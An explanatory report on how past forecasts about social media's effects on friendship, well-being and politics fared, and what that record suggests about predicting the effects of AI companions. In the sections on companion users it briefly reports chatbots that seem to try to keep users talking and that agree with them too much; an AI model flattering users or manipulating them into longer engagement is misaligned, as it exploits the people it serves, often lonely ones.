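# What failed forecasts about social media teach about predicting the effects of AI companions

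## Social media, AI companions and the ways a forecast can fail

Social media are online services where people post text, pictures and videos and follow what others post. AI companions are conversational AI systems that people use for friendship, emotional support or romance. Since the mid-2000s, academics, journalists, campaigners and company executives have predicted how social media would affect friendship, politics and mental health. Many of those predictions proved wrong or exaggerated, some warnings proved right, and many others were too vague to check. The same kinds of people now make similar predictions about AI companions, and the record on social media gives some idea of how far to trust them.

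Early social networks were built around people the user already knew. On Myspace, which opened in 2003, and Facebook, which opened to the general public in 2006, members created profiles, linked them to their friends' profiles and read what those friends posted. Over the following decade, the companies replaced the list of friends' posts with a feed that software ranks by guessing what will hold each user's attention, and much of what TikTok or Instagram now shows is short video from strangers. "Social media" therefore meant something different in 2008 from what it means in 2026, which matters when grading a forecast from 2008.

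In this report, "AI companions" means both products sold as companions and general assistants that people use as companions, because the general assistants seem to account for most of the use. Among the products sold as companions, Replika, launched in 2017, gives each user a customisable character to treat as a friend or partner, and Character.AI, launched in 2022, lets users chat with a large cast of characters, many of them created by other users. People also use general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in these ways, though their makers built them mainly to answer questions and help with work.

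### Three counts of companion users

Estimates of how many people have an AI companion depend heavily on how the question defines one, as three large surveys show. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for children and campaigns on their behalf, paid for the survey of US teenagers reported in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025). *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a survey of adult internet users by Elon University in North Carolina. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) is a journalist's summary of a survey of young people in 16 countries by the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital.

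| Survey | People surveyed | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 US teenagers aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | "How often do you interact with AI companions?" | 72% had done so at least once, 52% did so at least a few times a month |
| Rainie and Husser | 4,031 US adult internet users, May 2026 | "Which ways have you used AI in the past 6 months?" (seven of the answers counted) | 27% gave at least one of the seven |
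| Gallup, in Gault's account | About 16,000 people aged 15–22, May–August 2026 | Whether they had used AI for information, for advice or as a companion | 33% had used it as a companion |

Before answering, the teenagers read a definition of AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". It gave Character.AI and Replika as examples and added that ChatGPT or Claude could count if the teenager used them that way. A note told them that the survey was not about homework helpers. Even so, Robb and Mann warn that some respondents may have counted ordinary use of ChatGPT, which would inflate the figures. The 72% also includes anyone who had tried a companion even once. When the same teenagers chose phrases to describe how they used or viewed companions, 33% picked at least one social use (most commonly practising conversation), 46% picked "tool or program",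 and 9% picked "friend or best friend". The same sample can therefore yield 72%, 52%, 33% or 9%, depending on the measure used.

The Elon figure also rests on a broad definition. People qualified if they had used AI in the past six months for any of seven purposes: sharing thoughts and experiences, asking for personal advice, discussing feelings, seeking companionship when lonely, role-playing, romantic chat, or amusing or entertaining themselves. Asking a chatbot for a silly poem was enough. Of those who qualified, 66% had used AI for entertainment, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat, so about 5% of online adults had turned to AI out of loneliness and about 2% for romance. Of the "companion users", 45% called AI just a tool, like a search engine or a calculator. In its news release, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, Elon University nevertheless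 described the whole 27% as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI, which is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of entertainment. That description better fits the 31% of the group who told the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), the Elon institute that ran the survey, that they consider their chatbot a friend. They make up roughly 8% of online adults.

Small differences between accounts of Gallup's 33% show the same problem. Gault writes in one place that a third of respondents "had an AI companion" and in another that they had used AI as one. Antipov (2026), in *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*, a Russian-language report that puts the sample at 15,925, writes that this third had used AI for friendly conversation. A student who chatted with ChatGPT on one dull evening fits the last two descriptions but hardly the first.

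Differences of age and country make the three hard to compare, so it helps to look at surveys of one population in one year. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that one in ten US adults used chatbots for emotional support and fewer used them for companionship. Three months later, Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) found that 35% of US adults had ever used an AI companion app, and 8% called themselves frequent users. Part of the gap arises because Verasight's figure covers any past use and Pew's covers current use. The rest probably comes from how people interpreted "companion app". Only 8% of Elon's companion users had used Character.AI in the past six months, compared with 83% for ChatGPT, and only 1% named Character.AI as the chatbot they used most. It is therefore unlikely that a third of American adults have tried a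 product built for companionship.

The choice of figure shapes the argument drawn from it. Common Sense Media's press release for the teenage survey, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), quoted its chief executive, James Steyer, describing a generation "replacing human connection with machines". In the same survey, 80% of the teenagers who had used companions spent more time with their friends than with AI, and 6% spent more time with AI. Two days before the interviews began, Common Sense Media had published an assessment of companion products that led it to recommend that nobody under 18 use them. This may help explain why the headline featured the 72% who had used companions, though it does not make that figure wrong, and the full report states its limits.

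### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

Suppose somebody had predicted in 2023 that half of American teenagers would be using AI companions by the summer of 2025. The prediction would be right by the 52% figure and wrong by the 33% figure. A forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing the measure beforehand. A *scorable forecast* specifies an outcome (including how to measure it), a population, a date and a probability, so that anyone can check the result later. An invented example is "There is a 70% chance that at least 25% of 15-year-olds in this country will say in the 2030 national school survey that they often feel lonely, up from 20% now."

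Forecasts fail in four ways, and variations on the invented example give one of each:

- The share of lonely 15-year-olds falls to 17%. The forecaster had the *wrong direction*.
- The share rises, but only to 21%. Loneliness moved the way the forecaster expected and much less than expected, which is the *wrong size*.
- The share stays at 20%, while loneliness among people over 70, whose care homes have brought in companions, rises by ten points. The forecaster had the *wrong target*. A forecast can also miss its target by picking the wrong product or the wrong outcome.
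- The forecaster had written only that "AI companions will hollow out the friendships of a generation". This is *unscorable*: no result in 2030 could settle it, because it names no measure, date or probability.

These labels need some care. A single miss does not discredit a forecaster who said 70%, since three in ten such forecasts should miss; judging a forecaster's probabilities takes many forecasts. "Wrong target" can excuse almost any failed warning if its author may say afterwards that the danger lay in some other app or age group, so the label is fair only where there is independent evidence of harm, or of benefit, in the place the forecaster overlooked. An unscorable forecast may still be true, but nobody can learn from it.

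Much of the current talk about companions cannot be scored as a forecast, including some survey results. Rainie and Husser asked companion users how likely AI tools were to increase social isolation and loneliness in society "in the future", and a majority expected an increase. The question has a loosely defined outcome and no date, and an answer such as "probably" could mean 55% or 90%.

### Base rates, effect sizes and causes

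A forecast can also come true for reasons that have nothing to do with the technology. If loneliness among 15-year-olds was already rising by 1.5 percentage points a year, it would go from 20% in 2026 to 26% in 2030 even without AI companions. The *base rate* is how often something happens in comparable past cases, or would happen anyway without the thing under study. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, in which 54% of those who used AI every day felt lonely at least some of the time. So did 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never, which leaves a gap of 21 percentage points to explain.

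A forecaster has to take the base rate for a new technology from older ones, and the set of past cases chosen is the *reference class*. The American Institute for Boys and Men (2025), a research and policy organisation, looked to social media, which in its view spread "without guardrails", and argued for precaution with companions. Another forecaster might choose television, video games or self-help apps. If a forecaster lists ten earlier technologies that critics accused of isolating people and concludes that three of them did, the starting estimate for companions is 30%. If social media is the only case in the class, the estimate depends on how the forecaster interprets it.

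Whether an effect exists and how big it is are separate questions. Researchers usually give the size of a difference between groups in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Suppose scores on a loneliness scale follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and an SD of 10, so that about two-thirds of people score between 40 and 60. An effect of 0.1 SD is then one point. That is small for one person, since someone with an average score would go from being lonelier than 50% of the unaffected group to being lonelier than 54%. It can still matter across a population. If everyone's score rose by one point, the number of people scoring above 60 would rise from 159 to 184 in every 1,000.

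The average also doesn't show who is affected. A mean effect of 0.1 SD could come from everyone getting slightly lonelier, or from 95% of people not changing and 5% getting lonelier by two SDs. The second pattern is an example of *rare severe harm*, meaning serious damage to a small share of users.

None of this shows what caused the 21-point gap among the children. Common Sense Media's researchers offer two explanations: lonely children may seek support from AI, or relying on AI too much may push out healthier ways of coping. The second resembles *displacement*, in which a technology takes up time or attention that would otherwise have gone to other people. Something else could also cause both the loneliness and the AI use. One respondent to the Elon survey, quoted by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, is isolated by poor health and relies on AI for company. That person would add to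 a survey's correlation between AI companions and isolation, although the illness came first. Gallup also found more loneliness among young people who use AI as a companion, but its researchers caution that they cannot tell which way the influence runs, Gault reports. A larger one-time survey would measure the correlation more precisely but would not show its cause. Telling the explanations apart requires surveys that follow the same people over time or, better, experiments that assign the technology at random.

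### How good a precedent social media is

One reason to use social media as the reference class for AI companions is that both attract lonely people, possibly the same people. In Gallup's survey, six in ten young people said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, and users of AI companions were lonelier than other respondents. Studies of both technologies therefore face the same difficulty in telling whether the technology makes people lonely or lonely people are drawn to it.

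Many social media companies also make chatbots. Among the companion users Elon University surveyed, 64% had used Gemini, from YouTube's owner, Google. A third had used Meta AI, from the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and 19% had used Grok, which belongs to X. These firms know how to build products that hold attention, and 27% of the companion users told the university's Imagining the Digital Future Center that their chatbot at times seems to want to keep them talking.

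The public took up both social media and AI companions before researchers knew much about their effects. According to Common Sense Media, about 73% of American teenagers who were online used social networks by 2009, roughly three years after Facebook's public launch. Seven in ten teenagers had used generative AI (software that produces text or images on request) less than two years after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The figures come from different surveys with different definitions, and using AI for an essay is very different from befriending it, so they show only a similar pace of adoption. The American Institute for Boys and Men calls the evidence on companions weak and wants regulators to replace "ship then see" with "prove then scale".

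The most important difference between AI companions and social media is that a companion talks back. Social media mostly carries messages between people, and the harms that critics attribute to it, such as bullying, envy and exclusion, depend on other people. With a companion, software takes the place of the other person. Jaime Banks, who studies human–machine interaction at Syracuse University, told Newsday that chatbots are "social things" because they give off social cues and exchange information. Complaints about companions differ too, with 35% of Elon's companion users saying their chatbot at times agrees with them too much. A forecaster who simply applies the worries about social media to companions could easily focus on the wrong harms.

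Unlike a social network, an AI companion also works equally well if only one person uses it. A teenager who quits a social network while every classmate stays may lose touch with them. Researchers therefore distinguish the *local effect*, what happens to one person who starts or stops using a technology while everyone else carries on as before, from the *global effect*, what happens when a whole population takes it up or drops it, including to people who never used it. For social media the two may differ a great deal. Because companions don't depend on other users, experiments on individuals might come closer to measuring their full effect. They could still miss effects on people who never use a chatbot but lose company when a friend starts spending the evenings with one.

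Finally, companion use is private. Researchers spent years counting public social media posts, but a conversation with a chatbot has no audience. In Elon's survey, 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people. Bad experiences may stay hidden for the same reason. Among the children in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey who had used chatbots, 17% said one had shown or told them something unsuitable for their age, and 53% of those children had not told a trusted adult.

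## What expert panels predicted from 2010 onwards

Pew Research Center and Elon University began asking technology experts about the future of the internet in 2004, and Elon still does so without Pew. The organisers call these surveys canvassings. They invite people they have picked, who may pass the invitation on, so the percentages describe only the people who answered. The results are still useful because they show what hundreds of well-informed people agreed with on a known date. Their 2010 prediction about friendship and marriage was for 2020.

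### The 2010 vote

*The future of social relations* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010) reports a survey from the winter of 2009–10 in which 895 people chose between two statements about how they would see their own lives in 2020. Of these, 85% chose the statement that they would look back over their friendships, marriage and other relationships and conclude that "the internet has mostly been a positive force on my social world". Another 14% chose the same statement with "negative" in place of "positive". Both statements added that this would "only grow more true" afterwards.

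The organisers had built the core of the panel years earlier by searching documents from 1990 to 1995 for people who had made predictions about the internet. They then added people with a stake in the internet's development, and internet users who were on Pew's mailing list or whom other experts had brought in. They sent invitations by email, Twitter and Facebook. Half of the panel had been online since 1992 or earlier, and respondents worked at companies such as Google, Microsoft and Craigslist. Anderson and Rainie were not surprised by the result, since technology experts are "naturally inclined" to find such tools socially useful. Alexandra Samuel, who writes about technology, made the same point when the results came out. The 371 longtime experts voted almost exactly as the whole panel did, but this is weak confirmation because experts had recruited some of the other respondents.

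Ordinary users were less enthusiastic than the experts. *Networked Families*, an earlier Pew Research Center survey, found that 33% of online adults said the internet had improved their connections with friends "a lot", and 64% said it had done nothing for their ability to meet new people. Several members of the 2010 panel, by contrast, had met their husband or wife online.

The panel's main reason for optimism was that email and social networks offered "low-friction" contact. Keeping in touch took less money and time than before, and distance mattered less. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, wrote that emigrants used to leave their friends and family behind but now simply enlarge their social networks.

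Both hopeful and gloomy respondents also mentioned harms, including time taken from meeting in person, shallow friendships, the exposure of private information, retreat into like-minded groups and the spread of intolerance. Gervase Markham, a programmer at the Mozilla Foundation, said he knew what 15 of his friends had eaten for breakfast but not whether any of them was in serious trouble. Mary Joyce, co-founder of the activist group DigiActive, expected stronger ties with distant friends, somewhat to the detriment of the people nearby. Reva Basch, a writer on the internet, had joined social networks as an adult and worried about young people who had not yet learned to deal with others face to face. Most of the later worries about social media and friendship appear in these answers, but the majority expected the benefits to be larger.

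Anderson and Rainie warn that the surveys are "not meant to imply any type of futures forecast". They deliberately made the choice between two outcomes uncomfortable so that respondents would explain their reasons, and many added that both outcomes were partly likely. Yet the report opens by saying that over the next ten years the internet's social advantages "will far outweigh the negatives", although nobody had asked the panel how large the difference would be.

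### Did the 2010 statement fail?

The hopeful statement that 85% chose was about "my" relationships, and some respondents took that literally. *The 2010 Survey*, Elon University's collection of the anonymous answers, includes one from a person whose friends were scattered around the world. This person called the internet essential to keeping in touch with them but doubted that the same held for most people. Someone like that could choose the hopeful statement and still expect the internet to harm friendship in general, so the 85% is not a reliable measure of what respondents expected for everyone's relationships.

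The best test would have been to ask the same 895 people again in 2020. The nearest substitutes are surveys in which people judge the internet's effect on themselves, and their answers are mostly favourable. In 2014, 67% of American internet users said that communicating online with family and friends had generally strengthened those relationships, and 18% said it had weakened them (Pew Research Center, 2014). Four years later, 88% of online adults said the internet had been mostly a good thing for them personally (Smith and Olmstead, 2018, *Declining Majority of Online Adults Say the Internet Has Been Good*). That question covered everything people do online, including looking things up, so it is weaker evidence about friendship.

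The same adults were less positive about the internet's effect on society, which 70% thought had been good, down from 76% in 2014. The share who thought the internet had been good for them personally had barely changed from 90%. Among the minority who thought it had been bad for society, the most common reason, given by a quarter, was that it isolates people. Rainie had already noticed this contrast when he told Connecticut Public (2014) that there was a "pretty persistent narrative" of the web isolating people, while users themselves said it made things better.

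The gap between how people judge social media's effect on others and on themselves is wider among teenagers. Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health* found that in autumn 2024, 48% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age, while 14% said this about themselves. Both shares had risen since 2022, from 32% and 9%. In the 2024 survey, 30% said social media helped their friendships and 7% said it hurt them. A year later, in Pew Research Center's *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (2026), about seven in ten users of each app called their experience mostly positive and 3% mostly negative.

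These answers look contradictory, since the teenagers Pew interviewed are the "people their age". Some may underrate the harm to themselves or overrate the harm to others. Both judgments could also be right. If social media has little effect on most teenagers but seriously harms one in ten, a teenager who is doing fine could reasonably call its overall effect on the age group negative. The newsletter Techno Sapiens offers two explanations for why the worry about peers grew so fast, both consistent with Pew's figures: the platforms may have become worse, or teenagers may be hearing more often that social media harms people like them.

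Self-reports have a more basic weakness as a test of the 2010 statement, because nobody can observe the friendships they would have had without the internet. People who say the internet strengthened their friendships are comparing them with a guess. Still, the statement was a prediction about people's own judgments ("I see that..."), and surveys are a fair way to collect those.

The 2010 vote does not seem to have been wrong about the direction of the effect, since most people who take a side say the internet has been good for their own relationships. The announcement that benefits would "far outweigh" harms seems overstated, at least for teenagers, 43% of whom said social media neither helped nor hurt their friendships. The prediction that things would only improve after 2020 looks weakest. The share of teenagers who said social media made them feel they had people to support them through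 tough times fell from 67% in 2022 to 52% in 2024. This is the opposite of the predicted trend, though two years of data from one age group in one country cannot settle the question.

There is also a case for labelling these forecasts "wrong target", because many panel members had formed their closest friendships before they went online, and the later debate has mainly been about people who had not. But that label needs independent evidence of harm to young people, and teenagers' mostly favourable accounts of their own friendships don't provide it.

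The statement, as the panel saw it, is best described as unscorable because it has a date but no probability and no agreed measure of a "mostly positive force". On the nearest available measures, it was roughly right for most people, which is better than its reputation as early internet optimism suggests. One anonymous respondent made a prediction that can be checked, and it was wrong: that Google would own Facebook in 2012.

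### Why 85% of a panel is not an 85% chance

The 85% figure is the share of respondents who chose the hopeful statement over the other, not the probability that the internet would be good for relationships, even if the statement is read as making that general claim. A respondent who thought the hopeful outcome 51% likely would have made the same choice as one who thought it 99% likely.

The vote shows little about how likely the panel thought the good outcome was. If everyone voted for the outcome they thought more likely, and the split is rounded to 85 and 15, the panel's average probability for the good outcome could be anywhere from 42.5%, or slightly unlikely, to 92.5%, or nearly sure. The average is lowest if the hopeful voters put the probability at 50% and the others put it at 0%, which gives 0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 0% = 42.5%. It is highest if the hopeful voters put it at 100% and the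 others put it at almost 50%, which gives 0.85 × 100% + 0.15 × 50% = 92.5%. The written answers suggest that many votes were close calls.

Knowing each panelist's probability would still not make the average trustworthy. Averaging a large panel's answers cancels out errors only when its members make different ones. If most of them like the internet for the same reasons, adding a thousand similar people does not reduce the error they share.

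Each respondent was predicting his or her own verdict, so 85% can serve as an estimate of the share of these 895 early adopters who would be satisfied in 2020. It can't be used as a forecast for the public.

### The panels of 2018 and 2020

Opinion about technology companies had soured by the time of the 2018 and 2020 reports. Pew Research Center's *The Future of Well-Being in a Tech-Saturated World*, published in April 2018, reports whether 1,150 respondents, out of nearly 10,000 people invited, expected digital life to help or harm people's well-being over the next decade. This time respondents had a third option, and 47% expected more help than harm, 32% more harm than help, and 21% not much change. Of the same respondents, 92% believed that people could do something to reduce the harms.

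Pew Research Center's *Many Tech Experts Say Digital Disruption Will Hurt Democracy* (2020) reports a 2019 survey on how technology would affect "core aspects of democracy" by 2030. Of 979 respondents, 49% expected it mostly to weaken them, 33% expected it mostly to strengthen them and 18% expected little change. Marc Rotenberg, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, wrote that it had been "naive to believe that technology would strengthen democratic institutions". Brad Templeton, a former president of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted that earlier analysis had underestimated the threats and hoped this would happen less in future.

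The table compares these votes with those Elon collected about AI in 2025. Its last column excludes everyone who chose a middle answer or gave no answer, to make the later votes more comparable with the forced choice of 2010.

| Canvassing | What respondents judged | Hopeful | Gloomy | Hopeful share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | The internet and their own relationships, by 2020 | 85% | 14% | 86% |
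| 2018 | Digital life and well-being, over the next decade | 47% | 32% | 59% |
| 2020 | Technology and democracy, by 2030 | 33% | 49% | 40% |
| 2025 | AI and "the essence of being human", over the next decade | 16% | 23% | 41% |
| 2025 | AI and social and emotional intelligence, by 2035 | 14% | 50% | 22% |

The middle answer accounts for part of the apparent collapse in hope between 2010 and 2018. Among experts who gave a positive or negative answer, the hopeful share fell from 86% to 59%, compared with a fall from 85% to 47% among all experts. A 2024 survey of teenagers shows how much difference a forced choice can make. Among those who said social media either helped or hurt their friendships, 81% said it helped, but only 30% of all the teenagers did. The expert questions also changed in subject, and from "my" life to other people's. Ordinary survey respondents, too, give gloomier answers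 about other people's lives than about their own.

The public mood at the time of each survey probably explains much of the remaining decline. In 2010, many respondents justified their predictions by describing things they already enjoyed, such as reunions with old schoolfriends and video calls with family abroad. Pew Research Center introduced its 2018 report with the "techlash" (the public turn against technology companies) and the questioning of Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg in Congress the week before. Respondents answered before that hearing, but the complaints had been building for more than a year. The question also began by noting "increasing commentary and research" on stress, attention and happiness, which may have influenced some answers. By 2019, the background was the Brexit vote and the 2016 American election.

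Changing one's mind after 2016 is what a good forecaster should do, and Templeton's answer reads like an honest correction. But if a panel's predictions change only after the news does, a reader who already follows the news gains little from them.

Neither prediction is due yet, and both will be hard to grade. The well-being question has no measure. For democracy, an international index could show a decline by 2030 without showing that technology caused it. Paul Saffo, a Silicon Valley forecaster, said in the 2019 canvassing that the next five to seven years would "not be fun" and that a "sunnier digital upland" would come after them. Those years are now nearly over, and he did not say how to tell whether society has reached the upland.

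Pew Research Center's *Experts Predict More Digital Innovation by 2030 Aimed at Enhancing Democracy* (2020) reports that 84% of 697 respondents expected "significant social and civic innovation" by 2030. The organisers defined this as the creation of such things as new technology tools, legal protections, social norms or educational efforts. A few privacy laws and a school course on fake news might satisfy that definition, so the majority's prediction is almost certain to come true.

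### The 2025 panel on AI

*Being Human in 2035*, from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, describes a canvassing about AI from the winter of 2024–25. Its improved questionnaire included answers for mixed effects, for little or no change and for "I don't know". Of more than 2,000 people invited, 301 responded, and each multiple-choice question drew about 250 to 260 answers. Half of those who answered expected AI to change "the essence of being human" for better and worse in fairly equal measure. They were more pessimistic about specific traits. For social and emotional intelligence, 50% expected more negative than positive change and 14% expected the reverse. For mental well-being, the figures were 45% and 14%.

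Recruitment had changed less. The mailing list still included people whose predictions from the early 1990s Elon University had collected, although the organisers had added more than 1,000 names in late 2024. Esther Dyson, Howard Rheingold, Doc Searls and Jamais Cascio, prominent commentators on the internet since its early days, responded in both 2010 and 2025. The familiar criticism that such panels consist of technology enthusiasts may explain why this one expected large changes, but it cannot explain why the panel was gloomy. People who have spent decades on technology are likely to think it matters a great deal, and 61% of the panel expected the changes in human capacities to be at least "deep and meaningful", while only 8% expected almost none.

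The influence of the general mood is easier to check for 2025 than for 2010, because Elon University put the same questions to the public a few months after the experts. In its poll of 1,005 adults, *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035*, 55% expected a mostly negative effect on social and emotional intelligence and 9% a mostly positive one. The experts' figures differed from these by only five points each. The public was considerably gloomier than the experts about curiosity, creativity, decision-making and people's ability to reflect on their own thinking. Agreement between the two groups doesn't make either wrong, but it suggests that on the question closest to AI companions, the panel added little to what an ordinary opinion poll would have shown.

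The biggest problem is still the wording. Tests of emotional intelligence exist, but Elon University's survey did not name one. It also asked respondents to compare 2035 with the time before people used advanced AI tools but gave no starting figure, so in 2035 both sides could claim to have been right.

The written predictions about companions are also hard to test. Nell Watson, an AI ethics specialist, told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that future companions would offer relationships "perfectly calibrated to individual psychological needs", "potentially overshadowing" human ones. Because she said "potentially", no result could prove the prediction wrong. According to the center's summary, some respondents thought that many people would come to prefer an AI as a life partner, but "many" is too vague to test. Henning Schulzrinne, a computer scientist at Columbia University, raised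 the opposite possibility in Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* (2025). He asked whether bots could work as "training wheels" for social skills, which an experiment could test.

*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026), the next round from Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center, included a prediction by Greg Sherwin, a technology consultant, that relationships, sex and childbirth rates "will continue to plummet" as digital interactions replace them. This looks easier to check because governments publish birth rates every year. But Sherwin predicted that an existing decline would continue, so checking his forecast also requires an estimate of how far births would have fallen without chatbots.

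A better question for the same panel would be, "What is the probability that, in a national survey in autumn 2030, more American teenagers who use AI for company will say it hurts their friendships than say it helps them?" Every respondent would have to give a number, and the 2030 survey would show whose forecast was closer. Some panels already work this way, including the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks specialists for probabilities about AI. If Pew and Elon had asked for a probability in 2010, it could be scored against the teenagers' 30% and 7%, at least for young people.

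## What commentators predicted about politics

Unlike the Pew and Elon panels, who voted on statements written by others, commentators chose their own words, and their claims about politics were bolder and reached far more people. Some predicted that social media would free people from authoritarian rule. Others warned that personalised feeds would confine people to opinions they already held or, more recently, that AI-generated fakes would overwhelm the 2024 elections. Commentators rarely attached probabilities to these claims, but events and experiments have since tested all three to some degree.

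### Uprisings and the internet

Clay Shirky, who taught new media at New York University, was the best-known optimist. In *How social media can make history*, a TED talk from June 2009, he described how Facebook, Twitter and text messages let people in repressive countries get news past the censors. The same month, large crowds of Iranians protested over a disputed election. The journalist Andrew Sullivan announced that "The revolution will be Twittered!", and Prospect's *The net advantage* called the situation in Tehran "a key test". The Iranian government suppressed the protests.

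The two best-known replies came out within a few months of each other. Gladwell's *Small Change* (2010) discussed the 1960 sit-in by four black students at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina. As summarised in Common Dreams' *Is Social Networking Useless for Social Change?* (2010), it argued that movements need strong ties between members and a hierarchy to force change, while social networking sites offer weak ties and no structure. Evgeny Morozov's *The Net Delusion* (January 2011) argued that authoritarian governments were themselves using the internet to censor, spy, spread propaganda and keep people amused.

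The Brooklyn Rail's *Cyber Wars 2.0* (2011), a mostly favourable review of Morozov's book, complained that his "cyber-utopians" were straw men. Shirky's writing from that month supports the complaint. *The Political Power of Social Media* (2011) described both successful protests in the Philippines, Spain and Moldova and failed ones in Belarus, Iran and Thailand. Shirky expected social media to help mainly by strengthening civil society, over "years and decades rather than weeks or months", and most slowly under the harshest governments. He agreed with Gladwell's criticism of half-hearted online activism but thought it had little bearing on committed activists. He took more seriously the objection that governments were getting better at monitoring and co-opting these tools.

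Within weeks, events seemed to support a much simpler optimism. Tunisia's president fled in January 2011, and Egyptians occupied Tahrir Square in Cairo. Wael Ghonim, a marketing manager at Google, had anonymously created a Facebook page that helped start the Egyptian protests. On 10 February, Weintraub (2011) reported in *Google Executive calls Egypt Revolution 2.0* that Ghonim had said in an interview, "If you want to free a society give them Internet access". President Hosni Mubarak resigned the next day.

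The freedom did not last. Fanack, a website about the Middle East and North Africa, describes Egypt as once again under a military strongman, Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, with little or no democratic progress. In a later TED talk, Ghonim recalled a stronger version of his claim, that the internet was all a society needed to liberate itself, and added, "I was wrong." The networks that had united Egyptians had become a battlefield. Goldberg's *Is social media better at breaking than making?* lists the problems Ghonim identified, starting with rumours that nobody knew how to deal with.

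Both sides got something right. Shirky expected these tools to become part of nearly every political movement, and was already worried about Egypt's new controls on group text messages before the uprising. Gladwell's subtitle, "Why the revolution will not be tweeted", looked foolish by February 2011, but his point about organisation fits what came next. The crowd in Tahrir Square could help remove a president but was not organised to govern, as the army and the Muslim Brotherhood were. The optimists who celebrated in 2011 mistook the fall of a ruler, which is quick and visible, for the arrival of freedom.

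Ghonim changed his mind honestly, but his new view is not much better supported than his original claim, because both rest on one country and nobody can observe the Egypt of 2011 without Facebook. Shirky had warned that anyone who treats Belarus as typical will see Moldova as the exception, and vice versa. The few statistical studies he knew of suggested that digital tools probably did not harm democracy in the short term and might help it in the long term. That may be the most sensible forecast in the debate, but it is too vague to score for accuracy.

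### Filter bubbles

The law professor Cass Sunstein described the second danger in *Republic.com* (2001), before Facebook existed. He imagined people choosing news so closely matched to their tastes that they rarely met an opposing view, and he expected this to make them more extreme. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser blamed software instead of readers, because it learned what each person clicked on and quietly hid the rest. Both men predicted what people would see and how it would affect them, and they could be right about the first but wrong about the second.

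Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta worked with outside academics to test both. The academics took no pay from Meta, which had no right to block publication. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes Michael Wagner, the project's independent evaluator, who called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

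Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, began by measuring what American adults saw on Facebook. The median user got 50.4% of it from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from sources with the opposite leaning. Only about one user in five got more than three-quarters of what they saw from like-minded sources, and posts about politics made up about 7% of the median user's feed. Sunstein and Pariser were therefore half right about exposure. Feeds lean to one side, but few users are confined to it, and little of what they see is about politics.

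The team then ran an experiment with 23,377 volunteers. For a random half, Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed for three months, which cut their share from 53.7% to 36.2%. Surveys after the election showed no measurable change in eight attitudes the researchers had specified in advance, including belief in false claims and *affective polarisation* (dislike of the other party's supporters). The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. The volunteers whose feeds were changed also partly resisted the change, in that they were more likely than the control group to react to the like-minded posts they did see.

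In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to the research team's summary, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics), users with ranked feeds spent 73% more time on the platform than the average American user. Those with chronological feeds spent 37% more, or about a fifth less time than the ranked-feed group. The chronological group also saw more political posts, more posts from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, fewer uncivil posts. But after three months, neither their political attitudes nor their political knowledge differed significantly from those of the ranked-feed group.

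In the project's newest paper, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues studied pages, groups and accounts that repeatedly published misinformation. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, reviews the figures in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). The untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but 23% of accounts received nearly 80% of all their content. For three months, the team removed this material from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure in those feeds fell by about 70%, and none of the ten outcomes measured on either platform changed.

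### Meta's changes during the experiments

Meta was changing Facebook's feed while the academics studied it. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made 63 emergency changes around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Using separate data from Meta, they estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that showed less untrustworthy news than usual, and they did not report the changes.

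In the original study, the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency changes lowered the ranked feed's share by 24%, the gap without them would have been about 22%, since the ranked feed's share was 59.1% of the chronological feed's, and 59.1 divided by 0.76 is roughly 78. This correction is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the changes covered only part of the experiment.

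*Science* published the critique in September 2024 with a reply from the original authors, as Courthouse News reported. They had already acknowledged in their paper that the results might have been different under another ranking system. Wagner told the journal's editor that the researchers had not discussed Facebook's changes much among themselves.

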